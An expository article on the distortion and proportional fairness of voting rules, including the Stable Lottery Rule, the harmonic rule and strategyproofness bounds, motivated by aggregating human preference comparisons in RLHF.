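# Distortion and proportional fairness of voting rules for AI decisions

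## Rankings, utilities and the distortion of a voting rule

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Its basic object is the voting rule, which takes a ballot from every voter and returns a winner. Most voting rules use rankings, which record the order in which each voter places the options but not how strongly the voter prefers one to another. Distortion measures how much harm this missing information can do. It compares the total welfare from the best option with that from the elected option, in the worst case over all strengths of preference consistent with the ballots. A companion measure, proportional fairness, concerns how well a decision serves groups in relation to their size. Both matter for artificial intelligence because developers train language models on people's choices between answers, which are a kind of ballot.

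### Why developers collect comparisons

The usual way to train on these choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer shows an annotator a prompt and two responses from a language model, and asks which response is better. The developer uses many such judgments to fit a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a given response, and then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that this format is used because people can recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can specify what makes it acceptable.

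Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that some developers instead have annotators rank or score whole groups of responses. They want feedback to be natural to give, informative about people's values and usable for training. Free-text comments are natural and informative, but they were not usable for training with the methods of 2024.

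People find it much easier to say which of two policies they prefer than to work out that one is worth 0.62 to them and the other 0.35. *Optimal social choice functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2015) therefore treats a ranking as a practical stand-in for numerical utilities. A ranking also lets voters keep their exact valuations private.

Rankings do not record how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer response x to response y. If the 60 barely care and the other 40 find x useless, y would do more good overall. If the 60 care a great deal and the 40 would hardly notice the difference, x would do more good. The developer gets the same 60–40 record in both cases. Halpern and colleagues note that an even split can likewise come from a population in which everyone is indifferent, or from two camps with strong and opposite views. Collecting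 more comparisons of the same sort, one from each annotator, does not help, because those comparisons also leave out the strength of each preference.

### The definition

There are n voters and m alternatives, which are the options to choose from, such as policies, candidates or responses of a language model. For a language model, it is not obvious what the alternatives should be. Conitzer and colleagues first consider all possible settings of the model's parameters, which nobody could compare, and then the responses to a given prompt. Each voter has a utility for each alternative, a non-negative number for how good that alternative is for that voter. The voting rule's only input is a ranking from each voter. Each ranking is consistent with the voter's utilities, meaning that no alternative is ranked above one with a higher utility. The voter may rank alternatives with equal utility in either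 order.

The social welfare W(a) of an alternative a is the sum of all voters' utilities for it. A deterministic voting rule returns a single alternative. A randomised one returns a lottery, which is a probability distribution over the alternatives. A voter's utility for a lottery is the average of their utilities for the alternatives, weighted by the probabilities. The probabilities can also represent shares of a budget or of time. A language model can run such a lottery directly, since it usually draws its responses at random, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that on a controversial question drawing at random may be fairer than giving everybody the same answer.

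Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, introduced the measure itself. For a voting rule f,

distortion(f) = sup [ max W(a) / W(f(ballots)) ]

The maximum is over all alternatives a. The supremum, "sup", takes the worst case over all possible sets of ballots with m alternatives and all utilities consistent with those ballots. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. A distortion of 4 means that the outcome always achieves at least a quarter of the welfare possible with full knowledge of the utilities. One can picture an adversary who sees the rule's choice and then picks the utilities that make it look as bad as the ballots allow.

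### Two small elections

The smallest interesting case has two alternatives, a and b, and n voters who split evenly between them. Each voter's two utilities add up to 1. The ballots give no reason to prefer either alternative, so suppose the rule elects a. In the worst case, the voters who ranked a first are indifferent, with utility 1/2 for each alternative, and the voters who ranked b first have utility 1 for b and 0 for a. Then a has welfare n/4 and b has welfare n/4 + n/2 = 3n/4, three times as much. Electing b has the same worst case, with the two groups' roles reversed. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, opens with this example.

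Tossing a fair coin does help. Each voter's utilities add up to 1, so the toss gives every voter an expected utility of exactly 1/2, or n/2 in total, whatever the adversary does. Neither alternative can have a total utility above 3n/4, so the toss is at most 1.5 times worse than the best choice.

*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three voters, three alternatives and two sets of utilities, here called A and B, that would produce the same ballots. The table gives the utilities in the order a1, a2, a3.

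| Voter | Ranking | Utilities A | Utilities B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 over a2 over a3 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 2 | a2 over a1 over a3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | a1 over a3 over a2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Suppose a lottery gives a1 probability 1/2 and a2 and a3 probability 1/4 each. Under utilities A, it is worth 3/8 each to voters 1 and 2 and 1/3 to voter 3, so its expected welfare is 13/12. The best alternative is a1, with welfare 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 4/3. This is about 1.23 times the lottery's expected welfare, so someone who knew the utilities could have got about 23% more by choosing a1.

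Under utilities B, voter 2 cares only about a2, and voter 1 likes a2 as much as a1. The same lottery now has a total utility of 3/8 + 1/4 + 1/3 = 23/24. The best alternative is now a2, with 1/2 + 1 + 1/3 = 11/6, even though two of the three voters rank a1 first. The ratio rises to 44/23, about 1.91. Ebadian and colleagues checked that no other utilities that are consistent with these ballots and add up to 1 for each voter are worse for this lottery. Because distortion is a worst-case measure, the lottery's distortion on this profile is 1.91, and the lower ratio of 1.23 does not affect it.

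### Why utilities need a common scale

Both examples fixed each voter's total utility at 1. Without a condition like this, distortion in the two-option election has no bound. If every supporter of a values a at 0.001 and b at 0, while every supporter of b values b at 1 and a at 0, then electing a is a thousand times worse than electing b. Replacing 0.001 with a smaller number makes the ratio even larger.

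Lotteries do better. A lottery that ignores the ballots and gives each of the m alternatives probability 1/m has distortion at most m, because it picks the best alternative with probability 1/m and so achieves at least 1/m of the best possible welfare in expectation. No rule can improve on that order of magnitude. Boutilier and colleagues show this with an election in which every alternative is some voter's favourite. Any lottery must give at least one alternative a probability of 1/m or less. If one voter who ranks that alternative first values it enormously and all other utilities are tiny, the ratio of the best possible welfare to the lottery's expected welfare is near m. So when utilities are unrestricted, using the ballots does little to improve a lottery's worst-case distortion.

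Procaccia and Rosenschein ran into this problem at the start. They were writing about software agents, which, unlike people, usually have an exact utility for each option but may take part in elections that use only rankings. After proving that little is possible in general, they made the very strong assumption that every agent assigns the same utility to a given rank, with equal steps from last place to first. Boutilier and colleagues call this "extremely restrictive", which is fair because an agent's ranking then determines its utilities exactly.

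Caragiannis and Procaccia (2010), in *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication*, required only that each agent's utilities add up to 1. They still had machines in mind, such as a team of Mars rovers that must agree on one of a million joint plans. A rover would have to send about 20 million bits to report its utility for every plan on a scale of one to a million, but only 20 bits to name its favourite. Boutilier and colleagues then applied the same normalisation to human voters, for whom the obstacle is the effort of working out their utilities.

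Three kinds of normalised utilities are common in the literature. Unit-sum utilities add up to 1 for each voter, as in the examples above. Unit-range utilities give each voter's favourite the maximum value of 1. Approval utilities are either 0 or 1, with at least one 1 per voter. Ebadian and colleagues motivate approval utilities with project leaders who vote on how to divide a budget. Each leader can easily rank the divisions by how much money their own project gets. But a division's value to the leader depends on whether that money is enough to deliver the project, and the leader may not know how much is needed when voting.

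The choice between unit-sum and unit-range utilities affects how much influence each voter has. Someone who likes five of ten alternatives equally, and the other five not at all, has a utility of 1/5 for each good one under unit-sum and 1 under unit-range. Unit-sum therefore gives voters who like many alternatives less influence over each one. The choice also changes the distortion. In the evenly split election with two alternatives, switching from unit-sum to unit-range lowers it from 3 to 2 for a deterministic choice and from 1.5 to 4/3 for the even lottery.

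An old objection to adding up people's utilities is that their behaviour can't show how to put them on a common scale. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten changes the sum but none of that person's choices, even between gambles. Economists since Lionel Robbins in the 1930s have doubted that comparisons of utility between persons mean anything. Normalising assumes a common scale by giving each person the same total utility to distribute, even if a policy would ruin one person and mildly annoy another. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs interpersonal comparisons to be valid, and that such comparisons are not valid in every setting.

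The usual reply is that normalisation is a choice about how much influence each voter should have. If one voter has utility 1 for a and 0 for everything else, and another has utility 1/2 for b and 0 for everything else, the first has twice the say in which alternative counts as best. Giving every voter the same total utility removes that advantage, much as one person, one vote does. This seems the right defence, but it means that a distortion of 1.5 describes welfare after voters have been given equal weight, and so leaves out how much more one person may really suffer than another.

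Aziz, in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, offers another reply, which needs no comparison between persons. If an outcome has distortion d under normalised utilities, no other outcome can give every voter at least d times as much utility and at least one voter more than that, because its total welfare would then be more than d times as high. This conclusion compares each voter's utility only with the same voter's utility under another outcome, so it survives any rescaling of anybody's utilities. It is also much weaker than the welfare guarantee. Electing the sole favourite of one arbitrarily chosen voter satisfies it with d = 1, since every other outcome leaves that voter worse off. The argument therefore protects only this weaker conclusion from the objection, and the welfare guarantee, which most people care about more, still depends on the common scale.

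### Plurality, Borda and the price of a single winner

Under unit-sum utilities, a ranking places bounds on a voter's utilities, and these bounds help show what a deterministic rule can achieve. A voter's first choice is worth at least 1/m to that voter, because it is the largest of m numbers that add up to 1. An alternative in position k is worth at most 1/k, because the k − 1 alternatives above it are worth at least as much. Any alternative below first place, even the second choice, may be worth nothing.

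Plurality, the rule under which each voter names one favourite and the alternative with the most votes wins, relies on the only floor there is. Caragiannis and Procaccia need just a few lines to bound its distortion. With n voters and m alternatives, the winner must have at least n/m first places. Each of those is worth at least 1/m, so the winner's welfare is at least n/m². No alternative can have welfare above n. The distortion is therefore at most m². (With unit-range utilities the same count gives m, because a first place is then worth a full 1.)

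That guarantee is weak, since with ten alternatives it allows the winner to be a hundred times worse than the best. But no deterministic rule can guarantee a better order of magnitude, and Anshelevich and colleagues sketch why. An example of their construction has 800 voters and ten alternatives. Eight of the alternatives are each the favourite of 100 voters. The other two, x and y, are nobody's favourite, but 400 voters rank x second and the other 400 rank y second. Voters with the same favourite also have the same second choice.

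A rule that elects x has unbounded distortion, because voters may care only about their first choice, which would leave x with zero welfare. The same is true of y. The rule must therefore elect one of the eight favourites, say p, whose 100 supporters rank x second. Suppose those 100 are indifferent between all ten alternatives and give each a utility of 1/10. Suppose also that the other 300 voters who rank x second give all their utility to their own favourite, and that the 400 who rank y second divide theirs evenly between their favourite and y. Then p has welfare 10 and y has 200 + 10 = 210, which is 21 times as much. For general m the ratio is about m²/4, so another way of counting the ballots can improve on plurality's m² only by a constant factor.

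The Borda count does far worse. Each voter gives an alternative one point for every alternative ranked below it, and the alternative with the most points wins. Suppose half of the voters rank four alternatives a, b, c, d and the other half rank them d, b, c, a. Borda elects b, everybody's second choice, with an average of 2 points per voter, against 1.5 each for a and d and 1 for c. If the first half of the voters care only about a and the second half only about d, then b has welfare zero while a and d have n/2 each, so the ratio of the best welfare to b's is infinite. Plurality would have elected a or d on these ballots, and the best alternative could have had at most five times the winner's welfare. Procaccia and Rosenschein had already found that Borda's distortion is unbounded.

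Many voting researchers find this ordering of the two rules perverse. Plurality ignores everything below first place, and it suffers from the spoiler effect, in which a new candidate who resembles the front-runner takes votes from the front-runner and somebody else wins. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, add that Copeland's rule, which elects the alternative with the most head-to-head majority wins, also has unbounded distortion. They think such results have limited the influence of the distortion approach on the design of real elections. In their own model, where voters make random errors in their rankings, Borda and Copeland have lower distortion than Plurality.

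In an electorate with two hostile camps, most people would consider b, which every voter ranks second, a sensible compromise. The verdict against b depends on every voter finding it worthless. Boutilier and colleagues also show that the Borda count does best on average if each voter's utility for each alternative is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With four alternatives, a voter's first choice then has an average utility of 4/5, the second 3/5, the third 2/5 and the last 1/5, so b averages 0.6 per voter, against 0.5 for a and for d. Real opinions are not independent draws, as Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge, so this result does not vindicate Borda either. But it does illustrate that a distortion bound describes only the worst case, and that a rule with a poor bound may still do well in most elections.

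Much of the high distortion in this theory comes from requiring a rule to choose a single winner rather than a lottery over alternatives. In the two-option election, an even lottery halved the worst-case distortion, and the advantage grows with the number of alternatives, m. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) gives the current bounds for unit-sum utilities as order m² for deterministic rules and order √m for randomised ones. With a hundred alternatives, these are 10,000 and 10, ignoring constants.

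## The Stable Lottery Rule and the best welfare guarantee from rankings

For a decade, no known rule achieved a distortion of order √m, the best that a lottery can guarantee. Boutilier and colleagues came within a factor of log* m, the number of times one must take the logarithm, starting from m, to reach 1 or less. That factor is at most 5 for any realistic number of alternatives, but their rule was intricate and designed only for unit-sum utilities. Ebadian and colleagues removed the factor with the Stable Lottery Rule, whose main ingredient comes from the theory of electing committees. Their guarantee also covers unit-range and approval utilities.

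### Committees that leave out no large group

Suppose n voters elect a committee of k alternatives. A natural demand is that any n/k voters who agree should control one seat. A committee is stable if it meets this demand in the following sense: no n/k voters all prefer the same outside alternative to every member. With 900 voters and nine seats, for example, no 100 voters may prefer the same outsider to all nine members.

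Some elections have no stable committee. *Group Fairness in Committee Selection*, by Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2019), has an example with cyclic preferences and three seats.

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d, e, f |
| 2 | b, c, a, d, e, f |
| 3 | c, a, b, d, e, f |
| 4 | d, e, f, a, b, c |
| 5 | e, f, d, a, b, c |
| 6 | f, d, e, a, b, c |

Any three-member committee includes at most one of a, b and c, or at most one of d, e and f. Suppose it includes only a from the first group. Voters 2 and 3 both prefer c to a, and they like d, e and f even less than a. Two of the six voters are enough to claim one of the three seats, so the committee is unstable. The other cases work the same way.

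Cheng and colleagues got round this by drawing the committee at random. A stable lottery is a random committee of k alternatives such that, for every alternative, the expected number of voters who prefer it to the whole committee is below n/k. Here one could toss a coin to decide which trio gets two seats and which gets one, and then fill the seats at random from each trio. The expected number of voters who prefer c to the whole committee is then 2/3, which is below the limit of 2, and the same is true of every other alternative.

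### The rule

The Stable Lottery Rule uses committees of size √m, rounded up if necessary. Given the rankings, it works like this:

1. Find a stable lottery over committees of √m alternatives.
2. With probability 1/2, draw a committee from that lottery and pick one of its members at random.
3. Otherwise, ignore the ballots and pick one of all m alternatives at random.

The probability of an alternative a is therefore

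Pr(a) = Pr(a is on the committee) / (2√m) + 1/(2m)

In the earlier election where Borda elects b, half of the voters rank a, b, c, d and the other half rank d, b, c, a. The Stable Lottery Rule uses a committee of two here, and {a, d} is stable because it contains every voter's favourite. The rule gives a and d a probability of 3/8 each, and b and c 1/8 each. For any unit-sum utilities consistent with these ballots, the best alternative is worth at most twice as much as this lottery, whereas the worst ratio for plurality was 5.

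The same ballots can have several stable lotteries, and the rule's definition does not specify which to use. In this election, a coin toss between the committees {a, b} and {d, b} is also stable, because on average only a quarter of the voters prefer a to every member of the committee, and the same is true of d. Using this lottery makes b the most likely winner, with probability 3/8, and raises the worst ratio to 2.5. Ghasemi and colleagues show that, because of this freedom, adding a new alternative can raise the probability of an old one. This is awkward when options arrive one at a time, so they give a different method for that setting, with distortion of order √(m log m).

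### Why a stable lottery always exists

The shortest proof, from *Approximately Stable Committee Selection* by Jiang, Munagala and Wang (2019), uses a game between a designer, who chooses a random committee, and an opponent, who names an alternative. The opponent scores one point for every voter who prefers that alternative to every member of the committee. A stable lottery is a strategy for the designer that keeps the opponent's expected score below n/k, whichever alternative the opponent names.

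This is a zero-sum game, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem, it doesn't matter which player commits first if both may randomise. It is therefore enough to show that the designer can keep the payment below n/k when the opponent first commits to a probability distribution over alternatives.

The designer can copy the opponent by making k independent draws from the opponent's distribution and seating the results, filling any spare seats arbitrarily if some draws coincide. The opponent's alternative and the designer's k draws are then k + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be a given voter's favourite. The chance that the voter strictly prefers the opponent's draw to all the others is therefore at most 1/(k + 1). Summing over all voters gives an expected payment of at most n/(k + 1), which is less than n/k.

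The proof does not give a method for finding the lottery, and with 100 alternatives there are about 17 trillion committees of ten. But Cheng and colleagues have an algorithm that simulates the game, adjusting the players' strategies over many rounds, and comes close to the best solution in a reasonable time. That is enough, because the best solution keeps the expected payment to n/11 or less, and a stable lottery only needs it to be below n/10.

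### Why the distortion is at most 2√m

The proof assumes that no utility is above 1 and that each voter's utilities add up to at least 1. Unit-sum, unit-range and approval utilities satisfy both conditions. Let a* be the alternative with the highest welfare, W(a*).

Start with the committee half of the rule. Take any committee and add up the welfare of all its members. A voter who does not prefer a* to the whole committee likes at least one member as much as a*. A voter who does prefer a* may get nothing from the committee, but that voter's loss is at most 1. So the members' total welfare is at least W(a*) minus the number of voters who prefer a* to all of them. Under a stable lottery with √m seats, that number is below n/√m on average. Picking one member at random yields 1/√m of the total, so

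welfare of the committee half ≥ W(a*)/√m − n/m

The uniform half gives every alternative probability 1/m. Each voter's utilities add up to at least 1, so an even draw is worth at least 1/m to each voter:

welfare of the uniform half ≥ n/m

Adding the two lines cancels n/m and leaves W(a*)/√m. The rule runs each half with probability 1/2, so its expected welfare is at least W(a*)/(2√m), and its distortion is at most 2√m.

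Suppose there are 1,000 voters and 100 alternatives, and the best alternative has welfare 500. The committee half of the rule has expected welfare of at least 50 − 10 = 40, and the uniform half at least 10. The rule averages the two, so its expected welfare is at least 25, a twentieth of 500.

The guarantee fails without the uniform half of the rule. Suppose that 9% of the n voters have the same favourite, x, and that the other 91% divide evenly among 89 other favourites. Everybody ranks z second, and nine further alternatives come last on every ballot. The committee made up of z and those nine is stable, because at most 9% of voters prefer any one outside alternative to all its members, and the limit is 10%. If voters care only about their favourites, this committee gives them zero welfare. The uniform half still yields an expected welfare of n/100, or n/200 after the coin toss, while x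 has welfare 0.09n. The ratio is 18, close to the guarantee of 20. The definition of the rule permits this committee, although a sensible organiser would put x on the committee or compute the best lottery for the ballots.

### What no rule can beat

Boutilier and colleagues had already proved that every rule has distortion of at least order √m. For example, 100 voters choosing among 100 alternatives might form ten groups of ten, each with a different favourite. Any lottery must give at least one of these favourites, say x, a probability of 1/10 or less. In the worst case, the ten voters who rank x first care about nothing else, and the other 90 are indifferent between all the alternatives. Then x has welfare 10 + 0.9 = 10.9 and every other alternative has 0.9. The lottery's expected welfare is at most 0.1 × 10.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.9, so the welfare of x is at least 5.7 times as high.

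For general m, Boutilier and colleagues stated the bound as √m/3, but Ebadian and colleagues point out that the proof gives √m/2. So with 100 alternatives, no rule can guarantee a distortion below 5. The Stable Lottery Rule guarantees a distortion of at most 20, while rules that name a single winner can only guarantee one on the order of 10,000.

The bounds still differ by a factor of 4. For two alternatives, the best possible distortion is 1.5, or about 1.06 × √2. Ebadian and colleagues wonder whether 1.06 is close to the right constant in general. If it is, the best distortion for 100 alternatives is about 10.6. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) treats the order of magnitude as settled and studies how to compute the exact worst case of a given rule.

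The limit is also of order √m for approval utilities. Ebadian and colleagues' construction can be checked by hand with nine voters and 12 alternatives. Each voter has a different favourite, and the other three alternatives are s, t and u. Voters 1 to 3 rank s second, voters 4 to 6 rank t second and voters 7 to 9 rank u second.

Suppose a lottery gives s, t and u a combined probability of p. At least one of them, say s, has a probability of at most p/3. In the worst case, voters 1 to 3 approve of s as well as their favourites, and the other six approve only of their favourites. So s has welfare 3, each favourite has welfare 1, and t and u have none. The lottery's expected welfare is at most 3 × p/3 + 1 × (1 − p) = 1, whatever p is, so s has at least three times the lottery's expected welfare. Ebadian and colleagues count t and u as worth 1 each, which gives a ratio of 1.8 here and is enough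 to prove the general result. The Stable Lottery Rule would use a committee of four on these ballots, and the proof above then limits its distortion to 8.

In both constructions, welfare is lost because a group of voters agrees on an alternative to which the lottery gives little weight, and that group cares a great deal while everybody else hardly cares. Rankings don't reveal which group this will be, so the rule must not neglect any large group with a common favourite, and stability ensures that it doesn't. Groups smaller than n/√m can still lose out, but no voter's utility for an alternative exceeds 1, so such a group's loss is less than n/√m, and the uniform half makes up for it in the proof. A rule designed to represent groups therefore also protects average welfare. Proportional fairness addresses the separate question of whether the final lottery is fair to each group.

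### The harmonic rule and the price of strategyproofness

Boutilier and colleagues also proposed the harmonic rule, which is much simpler and has a guarantee nearly as good. Each voter gives 1 point to their first choice, 1/2 to their second, 1/3 to their third and so on. With probability 1/2, the rule picks an alternative with probability proportional to its points. Otherwise it picks one of all m alternatives uniformly at random.

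The points work because a voter's k-th choice is worth at most 1/k under unit-sum utilities, so an alternative's points are never less than its welfare. With 100 alternatives, each voter gives at most ln 100 + 1, or about 5.6, points. If the best alternative has at least 0.237 points per voter, the points half picks it with probability at least 1/24, and the whole rule picks it with probability at least about 1/47. If it has fewer points, its welfare is also below 0.237 per voter, and the uniform half alone guarantees the rule an expected welfare of 0.005 per voter, which again keeps the ratio to about 47. In general, Boutilier and colleagues get a bound of 2√(m(ln m + 1)).

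This argument fails for unit-range utilities, because a voter's tenth choice may be worth a full 1 to that voter and still gets only a tenth of a point. Ebadian and colleagues show that the harmonic rule's distortion then rises to order m^(2/3) (log m)^(1/3). For 100 alternatives, their upper bound is about 75, compared with 20 for the Stable Lottery Rule.

A variant of their worst case shows where the difference comes from. Among 900 alternatives, a fifth of the voters rank x fifth, and everyone else ranks it last. The other alternatives share the remaining places evenly. The voters who rank x fifth approve of their top five, and the rest approve only of their favourite. The harmonic rule gives x a probability of about 0.3%, and x provides 82 times the welfare of the resulting lottery. The Stable Lottery Rule uses a committee of 30. If x is not on the committee, at least 17% of the voters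 prefer x to every member. The rule limits this share to 3.3% on average over the committees it may draw, so x must be on the committee at least 80% of the time, which lowers the ratio to at most 44.

The harmonic rule has the clear advantage of being strategyproof, meaning that no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences. One can run it by drawing a voter at random and then drawing a position on that voter's ballot, with higher positions more likely. A ballot matters only if its owner is drawn, and then the honest order gives the best chances to the alternatives the voter likes most.

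Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh proved in 2018 that every strategyproof rule has distortion of at least order √(m log m) under unit-sum utilities, so no strategyproof rule can improve on the harmonic rule by more than a constant factor. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen proved a corresponding lower bound of order m^(2/3) under unit-range utilities. Requiring strategyproofness therefore increases the best achievable distortion less under unit-sum utilities than under unit-range utilities. With a million alternatives, the increase is a factor of about 4 in the unit-sum case and 10 in the unit-range case, ignoring constants.

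Strategyproof rules have higher distortion for large m because they are so restricted. Salvador Barberà showed in 1978 that if such a rule treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike, it must be a mixture of two procedures. One draws a random ballot and then a position on it, with fixed probabilities for the positions. The other draws two alternatives at random and chooses between them according to how many voters prefer each. This pairwise procedure selects any given alternative with probability at most 2/m, so an alternative can get a much higher probability only through the fixed position probabilities. These add up to 1, so they cannot be high at every position where voters might rank a good compromise. A stable lottery can adapt to where voters actually rank it. For large m, the Stable Lottery Rule has lower distortion than any strategyproof rule can achieve, so it is not strategyproof.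 The bounds do not show how easily a voter could find a false ranking that benefits them.

The table gives the proven upper limits on distortion for 100 alternatives.

| Rule | Unit-sum | Unit-range | Strategyproof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Lottery Rule | 20 | 20 | No |
| Harmonic rule | 47 | 75 | Yes |
| Even lottery over all alternatives | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Plurality | 10,000 | 100 | No |

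### Leaving a decision to chance

Many people would object to settling a public decision by chance, especially with a rule that ignores the ballots half the time. In *Explainable and Efficient Randomized Voting Rules*, Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2023) concede that randomisation is generally unpalatable for rare, high-stakes democratic decisions, and note that hardly anyone selects representatives by lot outside juries, citizens' assemblies and a few similar bodies. But they consider randomisation well suited to the frequent, low-stakes decisions that are common in AI applications.

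They also object to rules like the Stable Lottery Rule because they are hard to explain. A big advantage of voting over an opaque algorithm is that people can be told how it works, and a rule that depends on the minimax theorem loses much of that advantage. So they looked at familiar rules with one simple random step added. These rules have much weaker guarantees. Picking an alternative with probability proportional to its Borda score has distortion of order m^(5/4), which is worse than ignoring the ballots. Picking with equal probability from a fixed shortlist cannot do better than order m^(2/3). The best such rule they found has order m^(4/5), and its shortlist has about 40 alternatives when there are 100 in total.

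The simple rules did better in simulations. Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues generated elections with 100 voters and up to 50 alternatives, in which the rankings were copies of a common order with varying amounts of noise. In almost every setting, electing a randomly drawn voter's favourite had lower distortion than all four deterministic rules they tested. But they still assumed the worst possible utilities for each set of ballots, which favours rules that spread probability over several alternatives.

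*The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023) shows how much the adversary matters by replacing it with random utilities from a known distribution. For every randomised rule, there is then a deterministic rule that does at least as well on average. This is because a lottery's expected performance is a weighted average over its alternatives, so at least one of them must do as well as the lottery. The welfare case for randomising therefore depends on not knowing how strongly people feel, and an organiser with a decent estimate of that has little reason to use a lottery.

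Ebadian and colleagues point out that no random draw is needed if the probabilities are used as shares of something divisible, such as a budget. The welfare guarantee still holds if a voter's utility is proportional to those shares. This seems a good way to avoid a random draw when a city is dividing money between projects, but not when it is deciding where to put its only airport.

The uniform half looks worse when probabilities are read as budget shares, though, because half of the budget is then split equally among all the projects, including ones that nobody wants. Ebadian and colleagues reply that the uniform part can be any fixed fraction, even 0.0001, and the distortion will still be of order √m. This is true, but with realistic numbers of alternatives, a small fraction can make the distortion very large. If the uniform part has probability q ≤ 1/2, the proof gives a bound of √m/q.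 With 100 alternatives and q = 0.1 the bound is 100, no better than an even lottery, and with q = 0.0001 it is 100,000. The actual ratios can come close to these bounds. In the example where 9% of the voters shared the favourite x, they would be 90 and 90,000.

In other models, the uniform half only does harm. If voters' costs are their distances to the alternatives, it can pick a far-away option even when all voters agree completely. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah, 2023) notes that the Stable Lottery Rule's distortion is unbounded in this setting. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) achieves a distortion of 2.1248 with a generalised stable lottery that has no uniform part.

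A safer fix is to take probability away from dominated alternatives. If every voter ranks c below b, moving all of c's probability to b leaves no voter worse off and cannot raise the distortion. In the election with four alternatives, this takes c from 1/8 to zero and b from 1/8 to 1/4. But a single voter who ranks c above b blocks the move, so an option that almost everybody rejects can keep its share of the uniform half unless somebody removes it from the ballot beforehand.

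## The proportionally fair lottery and the protection of groups

A decision can maximise total welfare and still leave some voters with nothing. If 80 of 100 voters want a, the other 20 want b and everybody cares equally, choosing a for certain maximises total welfare but gives the 20 no benefit. Proportional fairness gives that outcome the worst possible score. The measure averages, over all voters, the factor by which each voter's utility would rise or fall under another outcome.

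### From data networks to voting

The measure comes from research on communication networks, where many users share links of limited capacity. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, showed that simple algorithms for adjusting transmission rates settle at a proportionally fair allocation. Princeton University's lecture slides *TCP Congestion Control* give the condition. In the unweighted form, an allocation is proportionally fair if the users' percentage gains and losses from switching to any other feasible allocation add up to zero or less.

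Suppose two links in a row each have capacity 1. One user sends data over both links, a second uses only the first link, and a third uses only the second. The proportionally fair rates are 1/3 for the first user and 2/3 for each of the others. Giving everyone 1/2 would raise the first user's rate by 50% and lower the other two by 25% each, so the percentage changes add up to zero. Cutting off the first user would lower that user's rate by 100% and raise the other two by 50% each, which also adds up to zero. The fair allocation carries more data in total than the equal one, and it gives every user some capacity, which the allocation with the highest total does not.

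Ebadian and colleagues apply the same idea to a lottery x over alternatives. If u_i(a) is voter i's utility for alternative a, and u_i(x) is that voter's expected utility under the lottery, then

PF(x) = max over a of the average over voters i of u_i(a) / u_i(x)

Each ratio is the factor by which a voter's utility would change if alternative a replaced the lottery. Testing single alternatives is enough, because the result for any other lottery is a weighted average of their results. The best possible value is 1, since replacing the lottery with itself changes nothing. The value is infinite if the lottery gives some voter no utility and another outcome would give that voter some.

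Multiplying all of one voter's utilities by ten does not change the ratios between them. Proportional fairness therefore needs no common scale, and results about it hold for all non-negative utilities, whereas distortion has no useful bounds without normalisation. Proportional fairness still involves a value judgment about how to compare voters, because it counts doubling one voter's utility as much as doubling another's, but it does not require knowing whose utility was larger to begin with.

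Proportional fairness does need utility to have a meaningful zero, because it depends on percentage changes. A rise from 1 to 2 is a doubling, but if zero is moved so that every utility is 10 higher, the same rise is only 9%. Zero has an obvious meaning if utility is money spent on projects that a voter wants, but a less obvious one when alternatives can do harm, as with the site of a landfill. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues) shows that the usual definitions of fairness to groups fail in such cases, because a group acting on its own would harm everyone else. The guarantees below are for alternatives that benefit people to different degrees.

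### A formula that uses only the rankings

A voting rule uses only the rankings, not the utilities, so Ebadian and colleagues again take the worst case over all utilities consistent with the ballots. This worst case is much easier to find than the one for distortion, because one can choose each voter's utilities separately.

Take one voter and one alternative a. The voter values every alternative ranked at least as high as a at u(a) or more. If the lottery gives those alternatives a combined probability of h, the voter's expected utility is at least h × u(a), so switching to a multiplies it by at most 1/h. The adversary can reach this limit by making the voter like all those alternatives equally and the rest not at all. So in the worst case

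PF(x) = max over a of the average over voters of 1 / x(alternatives the voter ranks at least as high as a)

where x(…) is the total probability of the alternatives in the brackets. One can work this out by hand for a small election.

### Eighty voters against twenty

Return to the election in which 80% of voters prefer a to b. For the alternative a, the relevant probability is x(a) for the 80% and 1 for the others, who rank both options at least as high as a. For b the two camps swap roles. If a has probability p, the two averages are

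0.8/p + 0.2 for a, and 0.8 + 0.2/(1 − p) for b.

| Lottery | Probability of a, b | Average for a | Average for b | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority option for certain | 1, 0 | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| A random voter's favourite | 0.8, 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Best lottery | 2/3, 1/3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Coin toss | 1/2, 1/2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

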